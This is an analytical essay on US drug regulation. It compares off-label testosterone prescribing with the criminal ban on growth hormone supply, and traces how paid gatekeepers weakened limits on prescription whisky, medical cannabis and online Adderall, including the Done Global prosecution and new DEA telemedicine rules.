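Wider diagnosis explains much of the growth in stimulant prescribing, but off-label prescribing can also bring a drug to new users. US law treats off-label prescribing very differently for testosterone and human growth hormone, even though the two have similar appeal. Levels of both hormones decline with age, and both drugs tend to add muscle and reduce fat, which attracts athletes and middle-aged people who want to feel younger. Doctors may prescribe testosterone off-label, but anyone who supplies growth hormone for a use the government hasn't authorised commits a federal crime.

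### Two rules from one law

Both rules date from 1990. After hearings on the use of steroids in sport, Congress made them controlled substances and moved them out of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to Cronin's *Bureaucrats vs. Physicians*, growth hormone then took their place in that act. Louis Underwood, who spoke for the paediatric specialists who prescribed most of the country's growth hormone, had opposed treating it like a steroid. He told a House subcommittee that it had milder side effects, that nobody had shown it to improve athletic performance, and that controlling it as a steroid could hold back research.

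Congress kept growth hormone off the list of controlled substances, but the clause it wrote instead, 21 U.S.C. 333(e), is stricter about which uses it allows. It prohibits knowingly distributing the hormone for human use, or possessing it in order to do so, unless a doctor has ordered it to treat a disease or other recognised medical condition and the health secretary has authorised that use. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offence involves a minor. The clause targets suppliers, whereas possessing testosterone without a prescription is illegal even for the user.

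Lawyers and doctors disagree about how far the clause reaches. Perls, Reisman and Olshansky reported in *Provision or Distribution of Growth Hormone for "Antiaging"* (2005) that, in the FDA's view at the time, adults could lawfully receive growth hormone only for AIDS wasting or growth hormone deficiency. A doctor had to confirm the deficiency with a stimulation test and trace it to a cause such as pituitary disease, surgery, radiation or a deficiency in childhood. Cronin objected that the statute doesn't tell doctors how to diagnose a deficiency, and that the FDA's reading would control growth hormone more tightly than OxyContin. The dispute matters because a doctor who can't lawfully supply a drug for ageing may still be able to diagnose the approved disease in an ageing patient.

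### The rise and fall of "low T"

According to Perrone's Associated Press story *Only 12% of testosterone prescriptions are medically necessary* (2026), the FDA first approved testosterone in the 1950s for hypogonadism, or low levels caused by a medical disorder. In the early 2010s, drug companies spent millions on television advertisements for gels and patches that promised to relieve "low T", with symptoms including fatigue, weight gain and brain fog. By 2013 the drugs were earning more than $2 billion a year, although the FDA hadn't approved them for most of the advertised symptoms.

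Baillargeon and colleagues used insurance claims to measure testosterone use. In *Trends in androgen prescribing in the United States, 2001 to 2011* (2013), they found that use among men aged 40 or over rose from 0.81% to 2.91% in ten years. About a quarter of new users had no record of a testosterone test in the previous year. Their later paper, *Testosterone prescribing in the United States, 2002-2016* (2018), found that use among men aged 30 or over rose from 0.52% in 2002 to 3.20% in 2013, then fell to 1.67% in 2016.

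In March 2015 the FDA required testosterone labels to state that the drugs' safety and effectiveness had not been established for low testosterone due to ageing, and to warn of a possible increase in heart attacks and strokes. The first statement, known as a limitation of use, did not bind doctors.

The new labels can't be the only cause of the fall, because use had already peaked in 2013. Studies linking testosterone to heart attacks made news that winter, and the FDA opened a safety review in January 2014. But the labels probably influenced doctors too. John Mulhall, a urologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, later complained that many family doctors refused to prescribe testosterone to men with low levels because those men didn't fit the label.

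### The recovery

Bartelt and Cox (2026), in *After Nearly a Decade-Long Decrease, Testosterone Prescribing Rates Rising Again*, tracked testosterone prescribing as it fell and then recovered. They work for Epic Research, which analyses patient records from health systems that use Epic's software. Their data cover 109 million men who saw a clinician at least once between January 2012 and June 2026. The table gives the share of male patients with an active testosterone prescription.

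| Year | All men 18 and over | 30–39 | 50–64 | 65–74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.83% | 0.54% | 1.30% | 0.97% |
| 2016 | 0.73% | 0.50% | 1.13% | 0.78% |
| 2019 | 0.72% | 0.44% | 1.15% | 0.81% |
| 2021 | 0.64% | 0.35% | 1.07% | 0.76% |
| 2024 | 0.88% | 0.54% | 1.46% | 1.00% |
| 2025 | 0.93% | 0.57% | 1.57% | 1.06% |
| 2026, to 22 June | 0.95% | 0.60% | 1.55% | 0.98% |

More health systems joined the dataset over time, so the early figures come from fewer and less representative records. A prescription on a man's record also doesn't prove he took the drug. Old prescriptions can stay on a medication list after a man stops filling them, which may be why Epic's figures fell by only 12% between 2013 and 2016 while Baillargeon's fell by nearly half. Epic's data may also miss men who get testosterone from online services and specialist clinics that keep separate records, so the true recovery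 could be larger.

Bartelt and Cox warn against attributing the trend to any one cause, but the FDA's relaxed labels can't have started the recovery. Prescribing passed its 2013 peak in 2024, the year before the FDA began to relax them. The new labels may be helping to sustain the recovery, however.

### Who meets the criteria

The Endocrine Society recommends that doctors diagnose hypogonadism only in men who have both symptoms and consistently low testosterone on at least two morning tests. The usual threshold is about 300 nanograms per decilitre. To check how often doctors follow this advice, University of Michigan researchers reviewed the records of 200 randomly chosen men who had a diagnosis of hypogonadism and first received testosterone between 2020 and 2025. Only 12% had two low morning readings, a test of the pituitary hormones that control testosterone, and no condition that made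 treatment inadvisable, according to the Endocrine Society's *Testosterone therapy in men may be overprescribed, inconsistent with clinical guidelines* (2026).

The headline on Perrone's story turned this into a claim that only 12% of prescriptions are medically necessary, which the study can't support. A man with one very low reading and a damaged pituitary would fail the researchers' test if his doctor hadn't ordered a second sample, even though he might badly need the drug. The study covered only one health system, but it does suggest that doctors often skip the steps that separate men with a hormone disorder from men who are tired, overweight or sleeping badly. Of the 200 men, 63% were obese and 55% had sleep apnoea. Obesity can lower testosterone by itself, and the Society usually recommends weight loss first when obesity is the only identified cause.

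Online services may be even less careful. Perrone cites a 2022 paper by the urologist Justin Dubin, who found that only one in seven online prescribing companies asked basic screening questions, such as whether the man planned to have children. The question matters because taking testosterone shuts down the body's own production and can stop a man from making sperm.

### What the trials found

The FDA required a safety trial, TRAVERSE, and its results came out in 2023. The trial enrolled more than 5,200 men aged 45 to 80 who had heart disease or a high risk of it, symptoms of low testosterone, and two morning testosterone readings below 300 ng/dL. Half used a testosterone gel every day and half used a placebo gel. Over an average of 33 months, 7.0% of the testosterone group and 7.3% of the placebo group died from cardiovascular causes or had a non-fatal heart attack or stroke.

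TRAVERSE was designed to rule out a 50% increase in risk, and it did. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of events in the two groups, was 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 1.17, so the data are still compatible with an increase of up to 17%. About 61% of the men stopped using their gel early, which may have made the groups look more alike than they would have with steady use.

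The trial did find other harms. The Endocrine Society's *Statement on Testosterone Replacement Therapy* (2026) reports a roughly 50% relative increase in pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and more bone fractures. It adds that long-term safety, including the risk of prostate cancer, has not been established.

Researchers in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health screened about 51,000 men aged 65 or over to find 790 with clearly low testosterone and matching symptoms, then gave them testosterone gel or a placebo for a year. Testosterone improved libido, erections and other measures of sexual function, and had a small effect on mood. It did little or nothing for fatigue, memory or overall well-being. Yet Perrone reports that many men take it because they believe it improves their energy, mood and appearance.

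### How the rule changed

The FDA removed the boxed warning about heart risks in February 2025, citing TRAVERSE. On 10 December it convened a panel on testosterone. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA panel calls for easing restrictions on testosterone replacement therapy for men*, describes a group of urologists and federal health officials who urged the agency to broaden the label and suggested that testosterone no longer be a controlled substance. FDA commissioner Marty Makary cited a study in which more than a third of men over 45 had levels below 300 ng/dL, and said many of them weren't receiving treatment. But a low reading without symptoms isn't hypogonadism under the Endocrine Society's criteria, so his figure overstates how many men need treatment.

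The panel's format also drew criticism because the FDA's expert panels, unlike its traditional advisory committees, don't have to publish briefing documents, and their members face less scrutiny. In 2014, a traditional committee voted 20 to 1 to revise the approved uses, and the agency later limited the label. At the December meeting, Michael Davis, deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, did urge caution, saying that any wider label would need a clear scientific justification.

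The FDA's next step was fairly narrow. In an April 2026 Federal Register notice, it invited manufacturers to discuss approval of testosterone for low libido in men with idiopathic hypogonadism (low testosterone without a known cause). It cited published results on sexual function from TRAVERSE and the NIH trials, but stressed that any approval would still require substantial evidence of effectiveness.

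Two months later, on 18 June, the federal health department (HHS) announced that the FDA was asking manufacturers to delete the limitation on age-related low testosterone altogether. The FDA also wanted the warning against use in men with prostate cancer to cover only those whose cancer had spread. Davis, by then acting director of the drug centre, said the changes reflected the best available evidence. HHS cited the reassuring heart results from TRAVERSE, but not the findings on lung clots and fractures.

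Deleting the limitation is different from approving a new use. The April route required a company to show that testosterone works for a particular complaint. The June request simply removes the statement that the drug's safety and effectiveness in these men have not been established. It does so even for complaints such as fatigue, for which the best trials found little or no benefit.

### Screening the troops

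In a Department of War memorandum of 15 July, *Health and Human Performance Optimization to Enhance Military Readiness* (2026), Pete Hegseth ordered testosterone screening for all active-duty and reserve personnel aged 30 or over. According to ABC News' *Hegseth announces new policy to test troops for low testosterone* (2026), he said the plan was "not about artificial enhancement" and that treatment would be voluntary. But the memorandum linked testosterone therapy to "Human Performance Optimization", a phrase that fits enhancement at least as well as medicine.

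Hormone specialists objected. The Endocrine Society said there wasn't enough evidence to recommend screening men without symptoms. The American Association of Clinical Endocrinology said doctors should evaluate and treat only men whose symptoms and signs suggest hypogonadism.

The Department of War issued its first clinical guidance on 2 September. It withdrew the guidance within 24 hours, saying it needed updates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon abruptly withdraws testosterone guidance for 'High T' military program* (2026). The withdrawn version also covered women. It allowed off-label testosterone for postmenopausal women with a distressing loss of sexual function, at a tenth of the male dose, after doctors had addressed other causes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon expands hormone screening guidance to include female service members* (2026).

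The replacement, dated 17 September, covers only men and is more cautious than Hegseth's memorandum. The Defense Health Agency's *Clinical Practice Guideline for Testosterone Deficiency in the Male Service Member* (2026) starts screening with questions about symptoms and risks, and requires symptoms plus two fasting morning readings below 300 ng/dL for a diagnosis. Military doctors who follow it will test more carefully than most of the Michigan doctors did. But the guideline also lets a man with normal total testosterone qualify if he has symptoms and low free testosterone, the portion not bound to proteins. One of its four named contributors, the urologist Mohit Khera, had argued at the FDA's December panel for wider use.

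The Pentagon's language remained broader than its criteria. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, spoke of treating "suboptimal hormone levels" (ABC News, *Pentagon posts new guidance for mandatory testosterone screening*, 2026), a phrase that could cover many men who have no disease.

Screening could also produce a very large number of candidates. *Routine testosterone screening of US troops may require extensive follow-on care* (Kime, October 2026) describes a study in which 100,691 active-duty soldiers fell below the medical threshold on a single morning test. One low reading isn't enough for a diagnosis, so each of these men would need more testing.

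Doctors are also prescribing testosterone off-label to more menopausal women. Specialists discussed the trend at an FDA workshop on 17 September and cautioned that key questions about the long-term safety of this use remain unanswered, according to ABC News' *FDA examines use of testosterone prescriptions for menopause* (2026).

### Erosion or learning

There is a good case that regulators learned from new evidence. The FDA added the limitation in 2015 because it had little evidence of benefit and was worried about heart risks. Large randomised trials have since eased that worry and shown a benefit for sexual function. Shalender Bhasin, who helped lead both research efforts and co-wrote the Endocrine Society's guidelines, called the label changes "very welcome" but also wanted more research. The Society applies the same definition of hypogonadism at every age and thinks terms such as "age-related"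 blur the line between disease and normal ageing. Age alone seems a poor reason to refuse treatment to a 70-year-old man with symptoms and consistently low testosterone.

That argument works only if doctors apply the diagnosis strictly, and the Michigan records suggest that many don't. The men in TRAVERSE had symptoms and two low testosterone readings, so the trial's results are much weaker evidence about men whose doctors never established that their levels were low.

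The trials also don't cover the age group in which prescribing grew fastest. In Epic's data, the share of men in their thirties with a prescription rose by 63% between 2021 and 2025, compared with 39% among men aged 65 to 74. TRAVERSE enrolled only men aged 45 or older, and the NIH trials enrolled only men aged 65 or older. Men in their thirties are also more likely than older men to want children soon. Prescribing rose by more percentage points among men aged 50 to 64, so younger men don't account for most of the growth.

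Removing the heart warning and inviting applications for approval to treat low libido therefore both seem to respond to new evidence. Deleting the whole limitation seems more like changing a rule to match what doctors already do. Some of the men it affects will benefit, but nobody has good enough data to say how many. The case for erosion is strongest where men without a confirmed deficiency take testosterone for energy or performance.

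### Growth hormone under a criminal ban

Growth hormone's legal uses have widened too, but through formal approvals. In 2003 the FDA approved it for very short children with no known hormone deficiency. They must be at least 2.25 standard deviations below the average height for their age and sex. The shortest 1.2% meet that threshold, which would be nearly 900,000 American children, though the approval also requires that a child be unlikely to reach a normal adult height without treatment.

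The approval moved the exemption from a hormone disorder towards height itself, the step the President's Council on Bioethics worried about. But American doctors use growth charts based on fixed reference data, so treating one child doesn't push another below the height cutoff. The FDA also made this change openly, after reviewing trials, and set a numerical cutoff that anyone can check.

The evidence for giving growth hormone to ageing adults is far less favourable than the evidence for testosterone. Robert Perlstein, an FDA medical officer, told the US Sentencing Commission that a review of 31 studies had found minimal improvements in body composition and an unacceptable rate of side effects (Perlstein, 2008, *Sentencing of Food and Drug Offenses*). Perls and colleagues describe one of the trials, in healthy people aged 65 to 88, in which 38% of women on growth hormone developed carpal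 tunnel syndrome, compared with 7% of women on placebo. Other research found that growth hormone increased muscle but not strength.

Clinics sold growth hormone anyway, and prosecutors pursued some of the sellers. Perls and colleagues describe two Oregon doctors whom the state attorney general prosecuted for promoting the hormone as a harmless remedy for ageing. In another case, a company pleaded guilty to distributing it without doctors' orders, paid a $500,000 fine and forfeited $1.25 million from sales of an oral spray. Growth hormone works only by injection, so the spray probably had little effect. In 2007 two Pfizer subsidiaries agreed to pay nearly $35 million, partly to resolve allegations that one of them had promoted the hormone for anti-ageing and athletic use.

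Legal sales grew despite these cases. *Big Pharma cashes in on HGH abuse*, an Associated Press investigation by Caruso and Donn, found that US sales of HGH rose by 69% after inflation between 2005 and 2011, to $1.4 billion, while sales of the average prescription drug rose by 12%. Pharmacies filled about 340,000 HGH orders in 2011. Endocrinologists told the reporters that fewer than 45,000 Americans had a legitimate need for the drug. If each of them placed an order every three months, that would come to about 180,000 orders a year. Medicare, the health programme for older and some disabled people, paid for 22,169 HGH prescriptions in 2010, 78% more than five years earlier.

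The estimate of excess orders may be too high. Perls and colleagues put the number of adults with growth hormone deficiency at about 50,000, which already exceeds the AP's figure for all legitimate patients, though many of these adults weren't receiving treatment. If half of them were treated, along with about 40,000 children, legitimate demand would be around 260,000 orders, and the unexplained excess would fall from 160,000 to 80,000. It would be smaller still if some patients refilled every month. Medicare's drug benefit also began only in 2006 and then gained members, which may explain some of the increase there.

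The patients' ages are better evidence of unapproved use. Doctors told the AP that more than 90% of legitimate patients were children. Yet in the 2004 pharmacy data that Perls and colleagues obtained, 74% of growth hormone prescriptions went to people aged 20 or over, including 44% to people aged 40 to 59. Adult deficiency and AIDS wasting explain some of these adult prescriptions, but probably not all.

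Some of the sales growth may have come from existing users changing suppliers, so a rise in pharmacy sales can overstate the rise in use. A crackdown that began in 2006 cut the illegal flow from China, India and Mexico, and Caruso and Donn found that American manufacturers then met much of the demand. But pharmacy data also leave out the growth hormone that anti-ageing clinics sold directly to customers.

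### What the ban changed

Far fewer people seem to use growth hormone than testosterone. At one order every three months, the 340,000 orders in 2011 would have supplied about 85,000 people, while the FDA counted roughly 2.3 million Americans who received a testosterone prescription in 2013. Growth hormone might have had few users even without the ban, under the same rules as testosterone. It cost anti-ageing customers $6,000 to $12,000 a year and required several injections a week, while testosterone was cheaper and came as a gel. Drug companies could also market testosterone to the much larger number of men who worried about their sex lives.

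A ban on off-label supply puts more pressure on the diagnosis, which someone still has to check. Ageing isn't an approved reason to supply growth hormone, so an anti-ageing clinic has a motive to diagnose adult deficiency instead. Perls and colleagues warned that a low level of IGF-1, which clinics measured as a stand-in for growth hormone, doesn't establish deficiency if the comparison is with young adults. By that standard, a great many healthy older people would look deficient. The AP found doctors writing prescriptions on improper diagnoses, usually without consequences. Sellers can also get around the ban by switching products, as some have done with peptides marketed as growth hormone substitutes.

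Because of the ban, a company had to present evidence about short children as a defined group, and win FDA approval, before anyone could lawfully supply growth hormone to them. Testosterone faced no such requirement, and millions of men took it before the large trials were done. For a drug with weak benefits and frequent side effects, requiring the evidence first seems clearly better. But it can also delay useful treatment, because a doctor who sees a promising use for growth hormone in a rare disease can't simply try it, as they could with most other drugs. Nobody has measured how many patients lose out because of the ban, or how many older people would have started taking growth hormone without it.

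## Gatekeepers paid for each approval: alcohol, cannabis and online Adderall

Anti-ageing clinics had a motive to diagnose growth hormone deficiency because every diagnosis brought a sale. Anyone who decides who is eligible and earns money from approvals has the same motive, and over the past century it has weakened American limits on alcohol, cannabis and stimulants.

### What a wrong approval is worth

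Suppose a doctor earns a fee *F* for each approval and nothing for a refusal. A wrong approval has a probability *q* of coming to a regulator's attention, and it then costs the doctor *L* in fines, legal fees and lost income. A doctor who cares only about money will approve an ineligible applicant whenever

*F* > *q* × *L*.

As an invented example, suppose a doctor charges $100 for each approval, a wrong approval has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being detected, and the penalty is $50,000. The expected penalty is $50, so each wrong approval earns the doctor $50 on average. To remove the profit, the regulator would have to double either the penalty or the chance of detection.

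A subscription makes this harder. If an approved patient pays $80 a month for a year, the approval is worth $960. With the same $50,000 penalty, the regulator would have to catch about one wrong approval in 52.

Most doctors care about more than money and would refuse at these odds, but applicants can try another doctor. If each doctor turns away ineligible applicants 80% of the time, one who visits five doctors has a 67% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.8⁵). Advertising and online reviews shorten the search by pointing applicants to the doctors least likely to refuse.

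Paying doctors the same fee whether or not they approve removes the direct reward for approving, although a doctor who often refuses may still lose renewals and referrals. A doctor who approves hundreds of people a day is more likely to be caught than one who bends the criteria twice a week. Court records therefore tend to cover the extreme cases and are a poor guide to how paid gatekeepers usually behave.

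### Whisky on prescription

In 1919, just before Prohibition, the Supreme Court ruled on one such extreme case. A Memphis doctor named Webb sold morphine prescriptions for 50 cents each, and a druggist named Goldbaum filled more than 4,000 of them. According to the facts before the Court, one user came from another state and left with ten prescriptions, each in a different false name. The Court held that an order written only to keep a habitual user supplied was not a prescription. The ruling closed the loophole but also made many doctors afraid to treat addiction for decades afterwards.

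In the National Prohibition Act of 1919, Congress banned the sale of alcoholic drinks but let doctors prescribe them. Under the rules that Justice Louis Brandeis later quoted, a doctor needed a permit and could prescribe each patient no more than a pint of spirits in any ten days, about one bar measure of whisky a day. Nobody could refill a prescription. The doctor also had to examine the patient, or rely on the best information available if an examination wasn't feasible, and believe in good faith that alcohol would relieve a known ailment.

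Doctors commonly charged about $3 for an alcohol prescription, or roughly $50 in today's money, and pharmacists charged a few dollars more to fill it. John F. Kramer, the first Prohibition commissioner, cited a doctor who had written 475 whisky prescriptions in one day. But many doctors sincerely believed in the treatment. The American Medical Association had declared in 1917 that alcohol had no scientific value as a medicine, but when its journal surveyed doctors a few years later, 51% of those who replied called whisky a necessary remedy.

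In November 1921 Congress tightened the exemption by banning prescriptions for beer, limiting those for wine, and generally allowing each doctor only 100 prescription blanks in any 90 days. A doctor could then write about 400 prescriptions a year, fewer than Kramer's doctor had written in a day, and earn up to about $1,200 from them at $3 each. The cap let officials limit how often a doctor collected the fee without having to prove that any particular patient was healthy.

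A cap on each doctor's prescriptions does little to limit how many doctors prescribe. Historians often cite a figure of 11 million alcohol prescriptions a year in the 1920s. If that is right and doctors kept to their quotas, at least 27,000 of them must have been prescribing alcohol. Forged prescription blanks would lower that number, but the trade had clearly spread well beyond a few whisky mills.

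Samuel Lambert, a distinguished New York physician, sued in 1922 to stop officials from enforcing the quantity limits. According to the Supreme Court, he believed that some patients, including some of his own, needed more than a pint of spirits in ten days. He won in the district court but lost on appeal. The Supreme Court upheld the limit in *Lambert v. Yellowley* (1926), by a vote that Time reported as five to four.

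Brandeis's majority opinion accepted that the limit would bind honest doctors as well as dishonest ones. He reasoned that because medical authorities disagreed about whether alcohol was useful, Congress could keep quantities low enough to reduce the temptation to use prescriptions as a pretext for drinking. He added that the limit applied only to liquor fit to drink, so doctors remained free to prescribe other medicines that contained alcohol. Justice George Sutherland dissented, arguing that the Eighteenth Amendment gave Congress power over alcohol as a drink but not over the practice of medicine.

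In 1931 the Wickersham Commission, which President Hoover had appointed to study law enforcement, recommended abolishing the statutory limits on how much alcohol doctors could prescribe and how often, because the medical profession resented them. The commission still supported Prohibition. Congress relaxed the limits in 1933, and repeal came at the end of that year. No good estimate exists of how many prescriptions went to people who were ill, so we can't tell how much of this trade eroded Prohibition.

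### Medical cannabis

In 1996, California became the first state to allow medical marijuana, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Status of Marijuana and the Policy Gap with States*. The ballot measure, Proposition 215, named cancer, AIDS, glaucoma, chronic pain and several other conditions, then added "any other illness for which marijuana provides relief". A doctor's recommendation, written or oral, was enough. The final phrase made the named conditions nearly redundant, because the exemption covered any illness for which a doctor was willing to recommend marijuana. This is close to what Boorse called medical positivism.

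Doctors in California could only recommend cannabis, not prescribe it, because federal law recognised no medical use for it. Recommendations bypassed the pharmacies and prescription databases that help regulators notice a doctor who approves too many people. Patients didn't have to register with the state, so California has no full count of who recommended what. Some clinics advertised that applicants would pay nothing if the doctor refused them, so their fee depended on approval.

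Colorado did keep a registry, and its state auditor reported in 2013 that 12 doctors had recommended marijuana for about half of the roughly 108,000 registered patients. Those doctors averaged about 4,500 patients each, and one had more than 8,400. If every patient renewed once a year, the average doctor in this group would see about 18 of them each working day. Colorado's list of conditions was much shorter than California's, but more than nine in ten patients qualified through severe pain, which no laboratory test can confirm.

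Those figures suggest that the assessments were brief, but they don't show how many approvals were wrong. Many doctors refused to recommend a federally illegal drug to anyone, and some employers told their doctors not to, so patients in real pain had to go to the same few clinics as people who wanted to get high. When a few doctors give a large share of the approvals, there is good reason to audit them, but only an audit of their patients could show whether they were lenient.

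It is also hard to tell whether medical programmes led to general legalisation. Every state that had legalised adult use by 2024 had first passed some kind of medical law, so we can't compare them with states that legalised without one. Several of the mechanisms Volokh described could have contributed. Licensed shops made the trade look ordinary, voters saw few of the disasters that opponents had predicted, and businesses that grew under the exemption had money to spend on campaigns.

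But public opinion was moving towards legalisation everywhere. In Gallup's national polls, support rose from about a quarter of Americans in the mid-1990s to roughly two-thirds in recent years. California's voters also took 20 years to go from the medical law to legalising adult use, and rejected a first attempt in 2010. Some medical growers and dispensary owners opposed that measure because it could lower their prices. So an exemption can create businesses that profit from keeping the limit in place for everyone else.

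A medical cannabis programme probably makes adult-use legalisation more likely on the whole, but Oklahoma suggests that a very loose one can have the opposite effect. The state's 2018 medical law had no list of qualifying conditions, and at the programme's peak nearly one resident in ten held a patient card. Yet in 2023 about 62% of voters rejected adult-use legalisation. Some may have disliked what they saw of the medical trade, while others may have felt no need for a new law when a card was so easy to get.

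Federal law is now closer to state medical marijuana laws. On 23 April 2026 the Justice Department moved FDA-approved drugs that contain marijuana, and marijuana products under a state medical licence, from Schedule I to the less restrictive Schedule III, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026). Recreational marijuana remains in Schedule I, the category for drugs with no accepted medical use.

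The reasons for the order fit the pattern of rewriting a rule to match existing practice. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Places FDA-Approved Marijuana Products and Products Containing Marijuana* (2026) cited the states' long-standing regulation of medical marijuana and called for "a common-sense approach to this reality". The order also makes federal treatment depend on state licences, so two identical packets of cannabis can now fall into different federal schedules if only one came through a medical programme. A state with lenient criteria can in effect bring more people under the federal exemption. Marijuana Moment, a cannabis policy news outlet, reports that certified patients gain some protections but the order doesn't immediately bring the whole industry into compliance with federal law.

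Officials are still considering whether to move all marijuana to Schedule III. *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026), by the pro-reform group NORML, reports that only opponents of the change could take part in a hearing over the summer. The parties filed their final briefs in early November, before the judge had issued a recommendation (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*). Rescheduling would still not legalise recreational sales, because federal law requires a prescription for Schedule III drugs.

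### Done Global

Cannabis clinics and doctors who prescribed whisky mostly set their own fees. At Done Global, a Californian company that sold ADHD treatment online, executives designed the pay, the software and the clinical rules together. The fullest public accounts come from the agencies that investigated the company. Those accounts stress the worst conduct, but a jury convicted Done's founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, the psychiatrist David Brody.

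Done spent more than $40 million on social media advertisements to find applicants. Many of the ads suggested to people who were only inattentive or lacked structure at home that they had ADHD. Done also bought search advertisements aimed at people looking for Adderall without a prescription, according to the DEA's *Digital Health Company Cofounder/CEO and Clinical President Convicted in $100M Adderall Distribution*. Customers then paid a monthly subscription.

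Done also limited first appointments to 30 minutes, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in *Trump administration set to extend COVID telehealth rules for ADHD medications*, an article from the charity Understood. Prosecutors said a typical examination lasts at least twice as long. Managers pressed clinicians to diagnose ADHD and prescribe stimulants even when the clinicians doubted the diagnosis. Customers who complained about a refusal could get a second opinion from another Done clinician, so they didn't have to search for a more lenient one themselves.

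After the diagnosis, Done refused to pay clinicians for follow-up care but paid some of them up to $60,000 a month for signing refills. Software sent a monthly message saying the patient wanted a refill, and a clinician approved it, often without contacting the patient. The IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026) reports that some patients went years without seeing a clinician, and that refills continued through involuntary psychiatric stays and after patients had died.

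Brody signed prescriptions totaling 394,324 pills for 6,559 people he had never evaluated and whose records he had not read. That is about 60 pills each, or a month's supply at two a day. He said a refill took him 30 seconds. At that speed, signing one prescription for each patient would have taken about 55 hours.

Done also removed gatekeepers who did their job. It fired or declined to hire clinicians who refused to comply, and it barred others from discharging patients. Three mothers testified that they had tried to warn the company to stop prescribing to their children. When clinical leaders warned of legal consequences, Ruthia He offered to buy a luxury car for the first person arrested, which would offset the penalty in the earlier formula.

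Two other checks, by insurers and pharmacies, worked slightly better. Insurers often require prior authorisation, which means the prescriber must justify a drug before the insurer will pay for it. Done got past this by falsely stating that patients had taken urine drug tests and had already tried non-stimulants, and insurers paid about $12.3 million. In 2022 national pharmacy chains began to block Done's prescriptions. Its founder then set up a second company, Mindful Mental Wellness, to get around the blocks.

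In November 2025 the jury convicted both executives of distributing controlled substances, conspiring to distribute them, and conspiring to commit health care fraud. It also convicted Ruthia He of conspiring to obstruct justice. On 7 July 2026 the court sentenced her to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined them $1 million each. The sentencing release put the total at over 37 million pills, while the DEA had put it at 40 million after the trial.

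Thirty-seven million pills is a lot for one company but a small share of the national market. At 60 pills a prescription, it would be about 620,000 prescriptions, which is less than 1% of the stimulant prescriptions that US pharmacies dispensed in 2023, even if Done had issued them all in one year. Done's prescribing shows how far payment can corrupt an eligibility test, but it can't explain much of the growth in adult prescribing.

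Done's competitor Cerebral also charged a monthly fee and gave new patients 30-minute appointments, and its clinicians also complained of pressure to prescribe. Cerebral stopped prescribing ADHD drugs in 2022 and agreed in 2024 to pay $3.6 million to avoid prosecution.

Laughery's slides for the DEA describe a wider group of online companies with similar features. They take no insurance, so no insurer reviews the visit. They charge by subscription rather than by appointment, which discourages clinicians from seeing a patient twice in a month. They mostly offer one service that always leads to one type of controlled drug, and controlled drugs make up more than 90% of what they prescribe. Most of their prescribers are nurse practitioners without a psychiatric specialism.

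These are useful warning signs, though the slides don't name the companies or explain how the agency chose them. Some of the signs would also appear at an honest clinic, since one that treats only adult ADHD will mostly prescribe stimulants, the usual treatment. The subscription without follow-up seems a stronger warning sign, because the clinic earns the same amount whether or not anyone checks on the patient.

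### The rules for online prescribing

Done could work entirely online because the government had suspended a rule meant to prevent this kind of business. The rule comes from a 2008 law named after Ryan Haight, who died at 18 from an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller he had bought from an online pharmacy. The doctor who prescribed it had never examined him. The law generally requires at least one in-person evaluation before a clinician prescribes a controlled drug over the internet. It also allowed the DEA to create a special registration that would let clinicians prescribe these drugs without meeting patients first, but the agency didn't finish one for 18 years.

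In March 2020, when the pandemic closed many clinics, the DEA let clinicians prescribe controlled drugs without an in-person visit. It tried to restore much of the in-person requirement in February 2023 and received a record 38,000 comments, according to MWE's *DEA extends telemedicine flexibilities controlled substance prescribing for 2026*. Many came from people who said they would lose their treatment. The agency backed down and extended the emergency rules four times, most recently to 31 December 2026.

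There is reasonable evidence that these rules helped people who had trouble getting care. According to CDC figures quoted in the Understood article, 46% of adults with ADHD had used telehealth at some point, about 30% had used it to get prescriptions, and about 9% had received their diagnosis through telehealth alone. One commenter in rural Montana lived 248 miles from the nearest ADHD specialist. Sid Khurana, a psychiatrist in Las Vegas, said that one of his patients in rural Nevada might face a six-hour drive, and that patients in his practice miss in-person appointments twice as often as online ones (Backus (2026), in *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth*). Missed appointments are a particular concern with ADHD because trouble with planning is a symptom.

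Many patients used telehealth, but some of them would otherwise have found a local doctor, so these figures don't show how many would have gone without treatment. The Understood article also cites research in which patients who got stimulants through telehealth were no more likely to develop a substance use disorder than patients treated in person. That is reassuring about online care in general, but it is weak evidence about companies run like Done, whose patients would be a small part of any broad sample.

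The DEA issued the permanent replacement, *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), on 2 December 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates two registrations for clinicians who prescribe to patients they have never met. The basic registration covers Schedules III to V, which include Xanax and the addiction treatment buprenorphine. The advanced one adds Schedule II drugs such as Adderall and is open to only seven specialties, including psychiatry, paediatrics and neurology (Kuntz, 2026, *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule*). Nurse practitioners without certification in the specialty need an agreement with a registered physician. Clinicians must also check prescription databases in the relevant states, which should make it harder for patients to get the same drug from several prescribers.

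Clinicians can keep treating patients after New Year's Day under the temporary authority, which lasts until 15 August 2027. Those who apply by then may continue while they wait for a decision.

The DEA dropped several stricter ideas from its January 2025 proposal, including a requirement that clinicians issue at least half of their Schedule II prescriptions through in-person care. The American Psychiatric Association warned that this "could lead to significant disruptions in patient care", according to Psychiatric News' *New Rule Allows Controlled Substance Prescribing Via Telehealth* (2026). The concern was valid, because an honest psychiatrist who treats rural patients entirely online would not have met the requirement. But like the limit on whisky prescriptions, it would have restrained high-volume prescribers without requiring a review of individual diagnoses.

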